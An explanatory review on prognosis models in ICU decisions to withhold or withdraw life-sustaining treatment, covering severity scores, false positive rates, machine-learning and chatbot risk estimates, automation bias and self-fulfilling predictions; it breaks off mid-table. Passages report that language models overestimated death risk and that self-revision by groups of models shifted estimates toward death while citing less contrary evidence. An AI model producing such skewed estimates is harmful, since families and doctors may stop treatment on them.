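# Outcome predictions and decisions about life-sustaining treatment: automation bias and shared decision-making

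## Which decisions are at stake, and who makes them?

Life-sustaining treatment is treatment without which a patient would probably die soon. It includes mechanical ventilation, dialysis (which does the work of failed kidneys), and vasopressors (drugs that keep blood pressure from falling too low). Intensive care units (ICUs) provide all of these, often to people who are too ill or too heavily sedated to speak. Someone else then has to decide how long to continue treatment, and that decision relies on a prediction of whether the patient will survive and in what condition.

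Doctors have always predicted patients' outcomes from experience. For decades they have also had scores that add up points for age, diagnosis and test results, and more recently they have had machine-learning models that estimate the chance of death or recovery from a patient's record. A calculated estimate may correct a tired doctor's guess, but doctors and families may also give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. Because patients usually die after life-sustaining treatment is stopped, a wrong prediction of death can go unnoticed.

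### Continuing, escalating, withholding, withdrawing

A team treating a critically ill patient can continue the current treatment or escalate it, for instance by adding dialysis when the kidneys fail. It can also limit treatment by withholding or withdrawing it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) defines withholding as a decision not to start or increase a life-sustaining treatment, and withdrawing as a decision to stop one the patient is already receiving. After a withdrawal, staff keep the dying patient comfortable by treating pain, breathlessness and agitation. A time-limited trial is a middle course in which everyone agrees to continue treatment for a set period and then decide again.

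Sviri and colleagues write that most intensivists and ethicists see no moral difference between withholding and withdrawing life-sustaining treatment, although doctors find withdrawing it harder. They also describe a European cohort of 5,021 ICU patients aged 80 or over, in which 53% of patients whose doctors withheld some treatment died within 30 days, compared with 93% of those whose doctors withdrew treatment. Part of that gap presumably comes from how ill the patients already were. But part of it comes from the decisions themselves, since a patient whose doctors have ruled out dialysis may never need it, while a patient who depends on a ventilator needs it continuously.

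Patients who have treatment withheld also differ from those who have it withdrawn. *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care*, a Danish study published in 2026, followed 694 adults with a brain or spinal cord injury in one specialised unit. Doctors withheld treatment from 7.2% of them and withdrew it from 17.9%. Patients in the first group were older and had more chronic disease. Those in the second were more deeply unconscious and more acutely ill, so their doctors based the decision to stop treatment largely on a judgement about the brain.

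### How many deaths follow such a choice

Between 10% and 25% of ICU patients die in the unit, most of them after somebody has decided to limit treatment. The best multi-country figures come from Ethicus-2, a study that collected data from 199 ICUs in 36 countries in 2015 and 2016. *End-of-life decision disparities according to the gross national income* (Martin-Loeches, Sprung and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 10,547 deaths from that study. Doctors had withheld treatment before 37.7% of the deaths and withdrawn it before 38.8%, about three-quarters in total. Where doctors had done both, the study counted the death under withdrawal. Another 0.5% of deaths followed deliberate shortening of the dying process. The remaining patients died after failed cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) or met the criteria for brain death.

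The overall figure hides a steep gradient by national income:

| Countries, by income | Deaths studied | After withholding | After withdrawal | After failed CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9,017 | 37.3% | 42.6% | 13.1% |
| Upper-middle | 1,373 | 42.6% | 17.1% | 35.1% |
| Lower-middle | 157 | 15.9% | 10.8% | 70.7% |

The bottom row is based on only 157 deaths, and no unit in a low-income country took part, so "three in four" is in effect a figure for rich countries. Martin-Loeches and colleagues also say that they cannot separate differences in resources from differences in practice with their data. For example, a hospital short of beds and staff may have fewer occasions to withdraw treatment.

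Wealth explains only part of this variation. The study's main report, *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide* (2021), found that among patients who died or had a limit placed on treatment, doctors had withdrawn treatment from 52.8% in Northern Europe and 5.8% in Latin America. One in five patients with a limit left hospital alive. The review *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* describes a similar spread in an earlier Ethicus study of 37 ICUs in 17 mostly European countries, where withdrawal accounted for 5% to 69% of cases, depending on the country.

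Doctors within one country disagree too. Graham (2020), in *Burying our mistakes*, describes a survey of 455 intensivists, neurosurgeons and neurologists about the same hypothetical brain-injured patient. About a third thought the outcome at one year would be unfavourable, a third thought it would not, and the rest were neutral. This suggests that what happens to a patient may depend partly on which doctor is on duty. Graham also reports that up to half of the decisions to limit treatment after severe brain injury are made within 72 hours of admission, when the prognosis is often still unclear.

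### Who decides for a patient who cannot

A surrogate is a person who decides, or helps decide, for a patient who has lost the capacity to do so. Some patients have named a surrogate in advance; otherwise, the next of kin usually takes the role.

The surrogate applies two standards in order. If the patient's wishes are known, the surrogate uses substituted judgement, which means working out what the patient would choose in this situation and choosing that. A daughter may therefore have to agree to something she would never choose for herself, or refuse something she badly wants for her mother. If nobody knows the patient's wishes, the surrogate and the doctors use the best interests standard, weighing the treatment's benefits for this patient against the suffering it would cause her.

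Surrogates mispredict what the patient would want in about a third of cases, partly because they substitute their own values for the patient's, according to a systematic review that Sviri and colleagues cite. *Shared Decision-Making With a Surrogate for Life-Sustaining Treatment of Critically Ill Patients*, a review protocol from January 2026, reports that about 19% of ICU surrogates have moderate to severe regret long afterwards. Sviri and colleagues also describe a study of 24 Canadian ICUs in which advance directives, the patient's written instructions, did little to limit the treatment that patients aged 80 or over received.

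The professional standard is shared decision-making, which the American College of Critical Care Medicine and the American Thoracic Society defined in a 2016 joint policy statement as a collaborative process in which clinicians and patients (or surrogates) make healthcare decisions together, based on the best available evidence and the patient's values and preferences. Clinicians contribute the medical facts, the surrogate contributes knowledge of the patient, and they deliberate before deciding. The process covers the overall goals of care and any major choice that depends on personal values, but not technical choices such as which antibiotic to use. Some surrogates prefer to leave most of the decision to the doctor, while others want to keep it, and the two societies accept both arrangements.

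That definition is still current. Sviri and colleagues used it in June 2026, and the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines on Adult End-of-Life Care in the ICU* (2025) update a different, older document, a 2008 consensus statement.

Shared decision-making allows doctors to say what they think should happen. In a 2012 survey of American intensivists, summarised in NEJM Clinician, 93% thought it appropriate to give surrogates a recommendation about continuing or limiting life support, though only 67% felt very comfortable doing so. In Ethicus-2, doctors cited the patient's prognosis far more often than anyone's stated wishes, which suggests that much of the decision starts with the doctors. In the deaths that Martin-Loeches and colleagues analysed, the reasons included a failure to respond to maximal therapy in 46%, poor quality of life in 32%, a request from the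 family in 17% and a request from the patient in 9%. More than one reason could apply to the same death, and a family that made no request may still have agreed.

When doctors and family cannot agree, the doctors' legal authority depends on where they practise. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in the Netherlands may lawfully withhold or withdraw treatment they judge futile. It adds that "futile" has no uniform definition, which is why many guidelines recommend that the team confer and meet the family first.

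Dutch doctors seem to care what the family says. Thoral and colleagues gave 36 intensivists and trainees at two Amsterdam hospitals 25 hypothetical cases each, and asked them to choose between continuing treatment, continuing it for a trial week, and withdrawing it. The patient's age and whether the patient or family would find future disability acceptable were among the strongest influences on the choice. The expected brain damage had surprisingly little influence. Thoral and colleagues suspect that the doctors used the patient's values to judge whether a given neurological outcome was tolerable. Because the cases were hypothetical, the doctors did not have to face relatives after deciding.

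In the United States, the matter falls mostly to state law, and there is no nationwide counterpart to the Dutch rule. Professional guidance fills some of the gap. The American Thoracic Society and four partner organisations hold that clinicians should not provide futile interventions, but Sviri and colleagues explain that a treatment counts as futile only if it cannot achieve its physiological goal. A ventilator that keeps oxygen flowing to a patient who will never wake does achieve that goal, so it is at most "potentially inappropriate". A doctor who wants to stop such treatment against the surrogate's wishes must first negotiate further, then seek a hospital review, look for another institution willing to take the patient, and obtain a review by an outside body. One of the four partners was the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, so the United States and the Netherlands differ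 more in law than in professional opinion.

Decisions about life-sustaining treatment depend heavily on the prognosis in both the Netherlands and the United States. In the Netherlands, it can support a finding of futility that permits the doctor to stop treatment. In the United States, it more often persuades a surrogate to agree to stop.

### What a prediction consists of

A hypothetical patient illustrates the terms used here. She is 62 and in a coma, on a ventilator, on the third day after a cardiac arrest that deprived her brain of oxygen. Her physician privately estimates her chance of regaining consciousness at 20%, while a computer model's estimate is 6%. Her daughter, who is her surrogate, has heard neither number.

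The model is an **outcome prediction model**, a score or algorithm that turns a patient's data into a probability of death, survival or recovery. Its 6% is a prediction that about six of every 100 patients with data like hers will wake. The physician expects about 20. On either estimate she will probably not wake, but many families would continue treatment if the chance of waking were 20% and stop if it were 6%.

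A patient can also wake without recovering well. **Functional outcome** means how well a survivor can think, move and live independently, and many patients care about it more than about survival. In one study that Sviri and colleagues cite, most seriously ill patients rated incontinence, or dependence on a breathing tube, as no better than death. Researchers measure function on short scales that are easy to misread. On the modified Rankin scale, Graham explains, 0 means no symptoms and 3 means moderate disability, where the person needs some help but walks unaided. On the Glasgow Outcome Scale, 5 is the best score, and "moderate disability" describes someone who lives independently but cannot go back to work. A "good outcome" in a study can include either kind of moderate disability, so it helps to know which scale the researchers used and which scores they counted as good.

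Three measures describe how good a model is. **Discrimination** is its ability to rank patients. The AUC (area under the curve) measures this as the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who woke a higher probability of waking than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

**Calibration** is agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% chance of waking, about 10 of them should wake. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. For example, a model that gave every patient half their true chance would put them all in the right order and its AUC would not suffer, but every family would hear a number that was far too low.

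The **false positive rate** applies once someone has used the probabilities to label patients, for example by labelling every patient with a predicted chance of recovery below 5% as "poor outcome". Among patients who would recover if treatment continued, it is the share wrongly given that label. If 50 of 200 comatose patients would recover with continued treatment, and the test labels 2 of those 50 "poor outcome", the false positive rate is 4%. This error can kill, because the label may lead doctors to stop treatment.

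**Automation bias** is users' tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking for themselves, and it leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the model's 6% is mistaken but the physician drops her own better estimate and recommends withdrawal. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, a sedative still in the patient's blood may be deepening the coma, but the software raises no alert and the physician doesn't check for it, as she once would have. Moving from 20% towards 6% is not in itself a sign of bias. If the model has the better record with patients like this one, the physician should move towards its estimate, provided she has first checked whether anything about this patient makes it wrong.

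## How accurate are outcome predictions for a single patient?

The comatose woman's physician put her chance of waking at 20%, while the model's estimate was 6%. How much weight the 6% deserves depends on how the model was built, which patients the data came from, and how often similar predictions have been wrong. Hospitals use several different kinds of prediction, and some were not designed for decisions about a single patient.

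### Scores that add up points

Severity scores are the oldest kind of outcome prediction. APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) appeared in the United States in 1981, and SAPS (Simplified Acute Physiology Score) followed in France in 1984. For APACHE II, the version in international use, staff score the worst reading of each of 12 physiological measurements over 24 hours, then add points for age and serious chronic disease. Liberski, Czajka and colleagues (2026) report in *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* that its designers used data from 5,815 patients in 13 hospitals. A score of 20 to 24 corresponds to a 40% risk of death for a medical patient and 30% for a surgical one.

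SAPS II works in much the same way, and its formula is public. If S is the patient's score, then

log-odds of death in hospital = −7.7631 + 0.0737 × S + 0.9971 × ln(S + 1)

A score of 40 gives log-odds of −1.11, or a probability of 25%. A score of 50 gives 46%, and 60 gives 68%. Very low urine output adds 11 points, so one abnormal measurement can nearly double a patient's predicted risk.

These scores rank patients fairly well over the short term. Liberski and colleagues cite a Polish cohort in which the AUC was 0.79 to 0.84 for death in the ICU but 0.66 to 0.71 for death after discharge. The scores are therefore weaker for the later months that families often ask about. They also give no probability of functional recovery.

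Doctors sometimes quote other ICU scores as if they were prognoses. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) grades how badly each organ is failing, and its designers warned against using it to estimate one patient's risk of death. A score above 20 on a similar scale, MODS, supposedly means a 100% chance of dying in the ICU, but Liberski and colleagues point out that this figure comes from 692 surgical patients at a single centre.

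Disease scores need fewer facts because each covers only one condition. The ICH score (Hemphill and colleagues, 2001) is for intracerebral haemorrhage, or bleeding within the brain. It uses five facts, including the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert).

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Glasgow Coma Scale 3–4 | 2 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale 5–12 | 1 |
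| Glasgow Coma Scale 13–15 | 0 |
| Haemorrhage of 30 mL or more | 1 |
| Blood in the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces) | 1 |
| Bleeding that began in the brainstem or cerebellum | 1 |
| Age 80 or over | 1 |

A hypothetical man of 80 has a coma score of 9 and a 35 mL haemorrhage in one cerebral hemisphere, with blood in the ventricles. He gets one point each for his level of consciousness, the volume of the haemorrhage, the blood in the ventricles and his age, and none for the location, which makes 4. Among the 152 patients in the original study, 30-day mortality was 0%, 13%, 26%, 72%, 97% and 100% for scores of 0 to 5, and nobody scored 6. His predicted risk of death within 30 days is therefore 97%. With the same findings on the day before his eightieth birthday, he would have scored 3 and his predicted risk would have been 72%.

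The 97% also comes from only 29 patients, 28 of whom died. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to almost 100%. Some of the 28 may have died because their doctors stopped treatment, which would raise the figure.

For head injuries, doctors have two larger models, IMPACT and CRASH, both from 2008. Both are sets of regression equations that doctors use through an online calculator. IMPACT is based on 8,509 patients from eleven studies. Its simplest version uses age, the best movement the patient can make and whether the pupils react to light, while fuller versions add scan findings, episodes of low oxygen or blood pressure, and two blood tests. It gives the probabilities, at six months, of death and of an "unfavourable outcome", which covers death, a vegetative state and severe disability. CRASH is based on a trial with 10,008 patients. It also includes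 major injuries elsewhere in the body, has separate equations for high-income countries and the rest, and predicts death at 14 days as well as death or severe disability at six months. Both models therefore predict how well patients will function, but only as one broad category.

Most of these tools use data from around the time of admission, but families often face the decision a week or more later. ProVent is a score for patients who have been on a ventilator for a long time, and its designers first tested it at three weeks. Jung, Caldwell and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the ProVent mortality prediction model*, tested it on day 7 in 541 patients with severe lung failure from a trial at 48 American hospitals. The score uses only age, trauma, platelet count, dialysis and vasopressors. Its AUC for death within a year was 0.72, compared with 0.65 for APACHE III. Calibration was excellent,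 with as many deaths as the model predicted.

So ProVent gives believable probabilities but is only moderately good at separating patients who will live from those who will die. The comparison with APACHE III also slightly favours ProVent, because ProVent used data from the seventh day and APACHE III used data from the first. Jung and colleagues add that ProVent cannot predict long-term disability.

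### Tests after cardiac arrest

After a cardiac arrest, doctors usually combine several tests. They check whether the pupils and corneas react, and whether an electrical pulse at the wrist produces a signal in the brain's cortex. They also record the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), measure a protein that dying nerve cells release into the blood, and look for widespread brain damage on a scan. Because sedatives can suppress some of these responses, guidelines recommend waiting and looking for agreement between tests. Doctors then label the prognosis "poor outcome likely" or "uncertain", so the false positive rate matters most.

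Suppose that 400 of 1,000 comatose patients would recover if treatment continued, and that a test flags half of the 600 who would not. The table compares two false positive rates.

| | Rate of 2% | Rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would not recover | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged, would recover | 8 | 20 |
| All flagged patients | 308 | 320 |
| Share of flagged patients who would recover | 2.6% | 6.3% |

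If doctors stopped treatment for every flagged patient, the worse test would lead them to stop it for 12 more people who would have recovered. The last row shows what a family wants to know, which is how likely recovery is after a bad result. This differs from the false positive rate because it also depends on how many patients would have recovered in the first place. If only 100 of the 1,000 would recover, the test with the 2% false positive rate flags 452 people, of whom 2 (0.4%) would recover.

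Small studies often cannot distinguish a false positive rate of 2% from one of 5%, because false positives can occur only among patients who recover. A study of 100 patients like these contains about 40 who recover. The chance of finding no false positives among them is 45% if the true rate is 2%, and still 13% if it is 5%. In either case, the researchers would report a false positive rate of zero, even though the data would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

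One false positive among 40 patients gives an observed rate of 2.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from nearly 0% to 13%. To show with reasonable confidence that the true rate is below 2%, researchers would need to find no errors among about 150 patients who recover, which means enrolling roughly 370 comatose patients. If doctors stop treatment after a bad result, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered.

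### Machine learning on records and EEGs

A machine-learning model also converts data into a probability, but it learns from thousands of past records with known outcomes instead of using points set by hand. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit those outcomes. The model can use far more data than a score can, including how measurements change over time. It can also learn patterns specific to one hospital that do not hold elsewhere, so external validation, a test on patients from a different source, is very important.

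*Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients*, published in August 2026, tested several such models on two outside databases. In one of them, eICU, the best AUC was 0.802, from a fairly simple network that beat more elaborate designs. That is no better than the older scores' results for ICU deaths in Poland, though the comparison is rough because the patients differed. The models were also partly miscalibrated, with probabilities squeezed towards the middle, so the predicted risk was too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk patients.

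*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports more promising results. Its system, Decision2Care, retrieves a patient's records one at a time and gives a new probability after each. For a woman of about 61 with a brain haemorrhage, the estimated risk of death within 30 days started at 55% and rose to 79% once the system had processed her scan report. For a man of about 52, it started at 60% and fell to 8% once the system had processed notes showing that he was awake and obeying commands. The woman died and the man survived, but the researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how accurate the system is overall.

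Across 8,565 entries from one Boston hospital, the system's AUC for death within 30 days was 0.871. On records from Stanford, it was 0.813 for 555 patients with a clot in the lung and 0.770 for 78 patients with pneumonia, only six of whom died. Bao and colleagues also compared the system's predictions after 12 hours in intensive care with three severity scores at 24 hours: SAPS II, the Oxford Acute Severity of Illness Score, and the Acute Physiology Score III (only the physiological part of APACHE III). For brain haemorrhage and head injury, the system ranked patients much better than any of the scores, with AUCs of about 0.87. For the six other conditions, including sepsis and pneumonia, the difference could have been due to chance. All these results measure how well the system ranks patients by risk, but not how closely its predicted probabilities match actual death rates.

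A model may also fail on unusual patients with little effect on its average accuracy. The Roanoke Star's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) describes research at Virginia Tech in which Tanmoy Sarkar Pias, Danfeng Yao and colleagues built artificial test patients in critical or worsening condition. Models for predicting death in hospital failed to detect 66% of the injuries. Doctors rarely see patients exactly like these test cases, but a model whose prediction barely changes when a patient's condition becomes dangerous is a poor guide for that patient.

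Researchers have also trained models on EEGs, mainly for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. These models analyse patterns across hours or days of recording, which a neurologist would struggle to review in full. The 2023 PhysioNet Challenge, a public competition, used data from 1,020 patients in seven hospitals. The organisers ranked entries by how many poor outcomes they detected with a false positive rate of at most 5%. That limit is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but in the example above it would allow 20 wrong labels among the 400 patients who could recover.

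### Asking a language model for the risk

A doctor can now also paste a patient's data into a chatbot, ask for the chance of death, and get a number such as 0.70. The large language model behind the chatbot was trained on a large amount of text, including medical text, but nobody has fitted its answers to the outcomes of a particular group of patients.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested how far to trust such numbers. They gave GPT-5.3 Instant, through the ordinary ChatGPT website, 18 facts about each of 435 patients with a brain haemorrhage, about 20% of whom died in hospital. They tried four wordings of the request and compared the predictions with those of a conventional machine-learning model trained on other patients' outcomes. The table counts a predicted risk of 50% or more as a prediction of death.

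| Method | AUC | Share of deaths predicted | Share of survivors wrongly predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.913 | 58% | 5% |
| GPT-5.3, plain request | 0.874 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-5.3, with example cases | 0.861 | 99% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.868 | 90% | 35% |
| GPT-5.3, with both | 0.864 | 90% | 33% |

The AUCs are fairly close together, but they don't show how often the chatbot wrongly predicted death. At the 50% cut-off, it did so for between a third and nearly two-thirds of the patients who survived. Adding example cases increased this error, probably because all the examples were patients who had died. Kuo and colleagues did not run a formal calibration analysis, but the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of error was between 0.74 and 0.88 for the chatbot, which strongly suggests that it overestimated the risk of death.

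The comparison somewhat favored the trained model, which had learned from patients at the same three hospitals. The chatbot was given all 435 patients in one batch, which no doctor would do, and a newer one that handled one patient at a time might do better. Still, a family could hear a very different number because of how a doctor phrased a question to the chatbot.

Giving the language model more background does not remove the problem. *Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit*, a 2025 preprint, compared APACHE II with language models given discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays. It described the results as promising but concluded that calibration and reliability needed work before clinical use.

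Having several models check one another may not help either. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a medRxiv preprint from September in which groups of language models reviewed and revised their own risk estimates for 1,607 encounters from each of two ICU databases. Revision raised the average predicted risk by 8 percentage points in one database and 5 in the other, without clearly improving the ranking of patients by risk. In 757 of the 761 cases where revision switched the prediction between survival and death, it switched from survival to death. The revised answers also mentioned contrary evidence less often.

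The word "overestimate" in Yesil's title may not be justified. A higher estimate is an overestimate only if it exceeds the real death rate, and Yesil gives no death rates for comparison. If the first estimates were too low, raising them could have made them more accurate. Still, the estimates shifted in only one direction with no clear gain in ranking, which is a bad sign in a tool that might influence decisions to stop treatment.

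### A probability for a group and a decision about one person

The model's 6% estimate for the woman in the coma means that about six of 100 similar patients would wake, but it doesn't identify which six. Whether or not she wakes, her outcome alone can't show how accurate the estimate was.

The number also depends on which facts define the group. Her physician may have noticed a faint response to her daughter's voice that nobody entered in the record. Patients with the same data and the same response might wake 20% of the time. In that case the 6% and the 20% are both correct for the groups they describe, but the physician's group resembles this patient more closely. (Of course, the physician may also have imagined the response.)

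*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, from June 2026, uses conformal prediction to try to measure how uncertain each patient's prediction is. In its usual form, this method gives each patient a set of possible outcomes ("dies", "survives" or both) and guarantees that the set contains the true outcome for a chosen share of patients, say 90%. If the set contains both, the doctor learns that the model cannot separate them. This is useful, but the 90% is again an average over a group, and the method may do worse for some kinds of patient.

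The same paper notes that hospitals use scores such as APACHE mainly for benchmarking, comparing the number of deaths in a unit with the number a model would predict for its patients. A score can work well for this purpose and still be misleading about a single patient. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% risk of death, when fuller information would put half of them at 10% and the other half at 50%. The model predicts 60 deaths, and about 60 patients die. The total is accurate, but the risk given to each family is 20 percentage points too high or too low.

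Timing also makes severity scores less useful for a single patient. A fair comparison of hospitals should use patients' condition on arrival, because their response to treatment partly reflects the hospital's quality. But that response is some of the best information available for a decision about one patient. A SAPS II probability based on the first day is the same on day ten, whether the patient has since come off the ventilator or gone into kidney failure.

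The scores also become less accurate as treatment improves. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a 2026 study from Hong Kong, reports that APACHE IV overestimated deaths in the city's ICUs from 2008 to 2018. A hospital can correct for this by recalibrating the score on its own recent patients, but a doctor who enters one patient's values into an online calculator usually cannot tell whether anyone has recalibrated it. Liberski and colleagues conclude that prognostic estimates should inform treatment decisions but not determine them on their own.

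### How well doctors predict without a model

Doctors predict outcomes better than chance, but not by as much as families might hope. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study in which 47 physicians and 128 nurses predicted whether 303 patients in five ICUs would survive to discharge and to six months, and whether they would return home, walk, use the toilet independently and think clearly. The predictions had a fair-to-moderate correlation with what happened. Accuracy varied with the outcome being predicted and the clinician's confidence.

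Bao and colleagues offer one of the few direct comparisons between doctors and a recent AI system. Three ICU clinicians predicted outcomes for 72 patients from the full records, while the system used about half of the records. After the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the cases, the system's AUC for death within 30 days was 0.90, and the clinicians' ranged from 0.88 to 0.93. The system and the clinicians performed about equally, but the sample was small and the clinicians could not examine the patients.

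The system and the clinicians were often wrong about the same patients, which may matter more. The system was wrong about survival at 90 days in 33 of the 72 cases, a high share because the researchers had deliberately included many of its errors. In 20 of those 33, at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong. A doctor may take the software's agreement as a second opinion, but both may have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same record.

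Doctors also disagree with one another, partly for reasons unrelated to the patient's illness. In *Estimating ICU Benefit*, Valley, Admon and colleagues (2018) asked 1,223 American critical care physicians how much eight hypothetical patients would benefit from intensive care, and randomly varied one fact about each patient. Agreement was poor, averaging 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect. No more than two-thirds of the physicians gave the same answer for any of the eight patients.

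Physicians rated the benefit higher when the description said that one ICU bed was available than when it did not mention beds, and lower when it said that the family was present. Neither fact changes what a ventilator can do for the patient. The patient's age also affected the ratings, which is easier to defend, but race or ethnicity did not. Valley and colleagues asked about benefit rather than survival, so the physicians may have agreed more about survival than these results suggest. Only 14% of those invited took part, but the comparison among them is still fair because the descriptions were varied at random.

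A doctor's work experience can also matter. In *Experience in Rehabilitation Medicine Affects Prognosis and End-of-Life Decision-Making of Neurologists*, Rogge, Witt and colleagues (2019) presented 70 German neurologists with the case of a 75-year-old man who was unconscious after a large brainstem stroke. They suspected that neurologists who had worked in rehabilitation would be more hopeful because they had seen patients improve over months. Of the 44 with such experience, 14 (32%) would have continued life-sustaining treatment, compared with 2 of the 23 without it (9%).

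The predictions differed less. Neurologists with rehabilitation experience gave somewhat better odds of recovery, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so the title claims more about prognosis than the data show. The study may have been too small to detect a real difference, or rehabilitation experience may change how doctors value life with a disability more than it changes their predictions. With 70 respondents and a response rate of about 15%, it is hard to tell.

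On a scale from 1 (recovery unlikely) to 10 (likely), the neurologists' answers ranged from 1 to 8, with an average of 3.6. Their average confidence was 7.4 out of 10, and those who gave the patient worse odds tended to be more confident. They cannot all have been right, but nobody can say whether the group was too pessimistic, because the patient was fictional. *Results from the national sepsis practice survey* acknowledges a related weakness, that predictions about a written case may differ from those a doctor would make about a real patient. In studies of real patients, doctors who expect death may stop treatment, which can make their prediction come true. For these reasons, surveys and bedside studies tell us more about how much doctors disagree than about whether they are too pessimistic or too optimistic.

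Showing doctors a well-calibrated score might improve their predictions. *Prognostic Estimates Among ICU Clinicians* (2024), a registered study, is designed to test this with ProVent-14, the version of ProVent for patients who have spent 14 days on a ventilator. It compares the one-year predictions of clinicians who receive the patient's score with those of clinicians who do not. No results appear to be public yet.

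## Can a prediction of death help to cause it?

Researchers measure the accuracy of a prediction by comparing it with what happened to the patient, but in intensive care the prediction often affects the outcome. A doctor who expects a comatose patient never to wake may recommend stopping treatment, and the patient then dies, whether or not she could have woken. A prediction is self-fulfilling when it changes treatment in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely.

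Graham writes that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. In several studies he cites, decisions to limit treatment were strongly correlated with a doctor's prediction that the patient was unlikely to survive. Some of these limits are hard to see afterwards, because a patient may stay in the ICU but never get brain surgery or monitoring of the pressure inside the skull. The correlation doesn't prove that predictions cause deaths, since the patients doctors expect to die are usually the sickest.

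### How a wrong prediction comes to look right

The process has five steps:

1. A doctor or a model predicts a poor outcome.
2. The doctors and the family stop treatment because of that prediction.
3. The patient dies.
4. The hospital's records now pair a poor prediction with a poor outcome, so anyone who checks will count the prediction as correct.
5. Researchers use those records to build a new model, which gives similar patients an even lower chance.

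Suppose 100 patients have scores that suggest a low chance of recovery. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80 of them, and all 80 die. Two of the other 20 recover. The recorded recovery rate is therefore 2%. If the 80 had the same chance of recovery as the 20, another 8 would have recovered with continued treatment, and the rate would have been 10%.

A model trained on these records will predict 2%. That lower number might lead doctors to withdraw treatment from 95 of the next 100 such patients. If the remaining five still have a 10% chance each, the recorded recovery rate will fall to about 0.5%. The same could happen with the ICH score for brain haemorrhage, which at least one study has linked to decisions to withdraw treatment.

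Withdrawing treatment also hides false positives. In the earlier example of tests after cardiac arrest, a test with a false positive rate of 5% wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 20 of the 400 patients who would have recovered with continued treatment. If doctors stop treatment for 16 of those 20, the 16 die and their deaths count as correct predictions. Only 384 patients recover, including the other 4 with false positives, so researchers will calculate a false positive rate of about 1%.

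The figure of 10% for the 100 patients with low scores holds only if the 80 had the same chance of recovery as the 20, which is doubtful because doctors do not withdraw treatment at random. In *Outcome in Patients with Isolated Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, a study of 169 people, the patients from whom doctors withdrew treatment had a median age of 67, compared with 54 for the rest, and had more severe head injuries. So the 80 probably had a worse chance than the 20. If their chance was half as good, 4 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, and the true figure would be 6%. If none of them could have recovered, the recorded 2% was correct.

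The true figure could also be higher than 10%. Families sometimes ask doctors to stop treatment because the patient would have refused to live with a disability, and some of these patients may have had a fairly good chance of waking. Doctors may also have given the other 20 less intensive care because they expected little, in which case even their 10% would be too low. Even if less intensive care did not change the outcomes of those 20, the records alone show only that the true figure was between 2% and 82%.

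Doctors also learn from these deaths. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, note that inexperienced doctors become experts by adjusting their judgement to their patients' outcomes. When a patient dies after treatment is withdrawn, the death seems to confirm the poor prognosis. They add that simply warning doctors about this kind of bias seems not to work. A doctor who checks a model's prediction against her own experience may therefore be relying on the same misleading deaths.

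### A higher AUC and more deaths

Retesting a model after doctors have started to use it may not reveal that its predictions are helping to cause deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that the model's AUC can even improve because patients die.

Their proof covers a deliberately simple case. The model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, and each patient either gets the treatment or does not. Before they had the model, doctors treated either all patients or none. Afterwards, they treat only those whose predicted outcome is above some threshold, so one of the two groups gets the treatment and the other does not. The mix of patients stays the same.

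For this case, van Amsterdam and colleagues define two terms. A model is *self-fulfilling* if

AUC after doctors use the model ≥ AUC before

and it is *harmful* if at least one group of patients has worse outcomes than before. Their "self-fulfilling" differs from the ordinary sense, because it describes how well the model ranks all the patients together and not whether any one prediction came true.

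Suppose a treatment improves survival in both groups, as life-sustaining treatment usually does. If doctors used to give it to everyone and now withhold it from the group with the worse prediction, the model is always harmful and self-fulfilling, provided that some patients in each group live and some die. It is harmful because patients lose a treatment that was helping them, and self-fulfilling because survival falls only in that group, which makes the prediction a better guide to who lives.

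In an invented example, a model predicts survival from whether a patient's pupils react to light. With treatment, 60 of 100 patients with reactive pupils survive, and 30 of 100 with unreactive pupils. Doctors then stop treating patients with unreactive pupils, and only 5 of the next 100 such patients survive. When a model can give only two predictions, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better prediction and the share of patients who died who had the worse one.

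| | Everyone treated | Only patients with reacting pupils treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, reacting pupils | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, unreactive pupils | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Share of survivors with reacting pupils | 60 of 90 (67%) | 60 of 65 (92%) |
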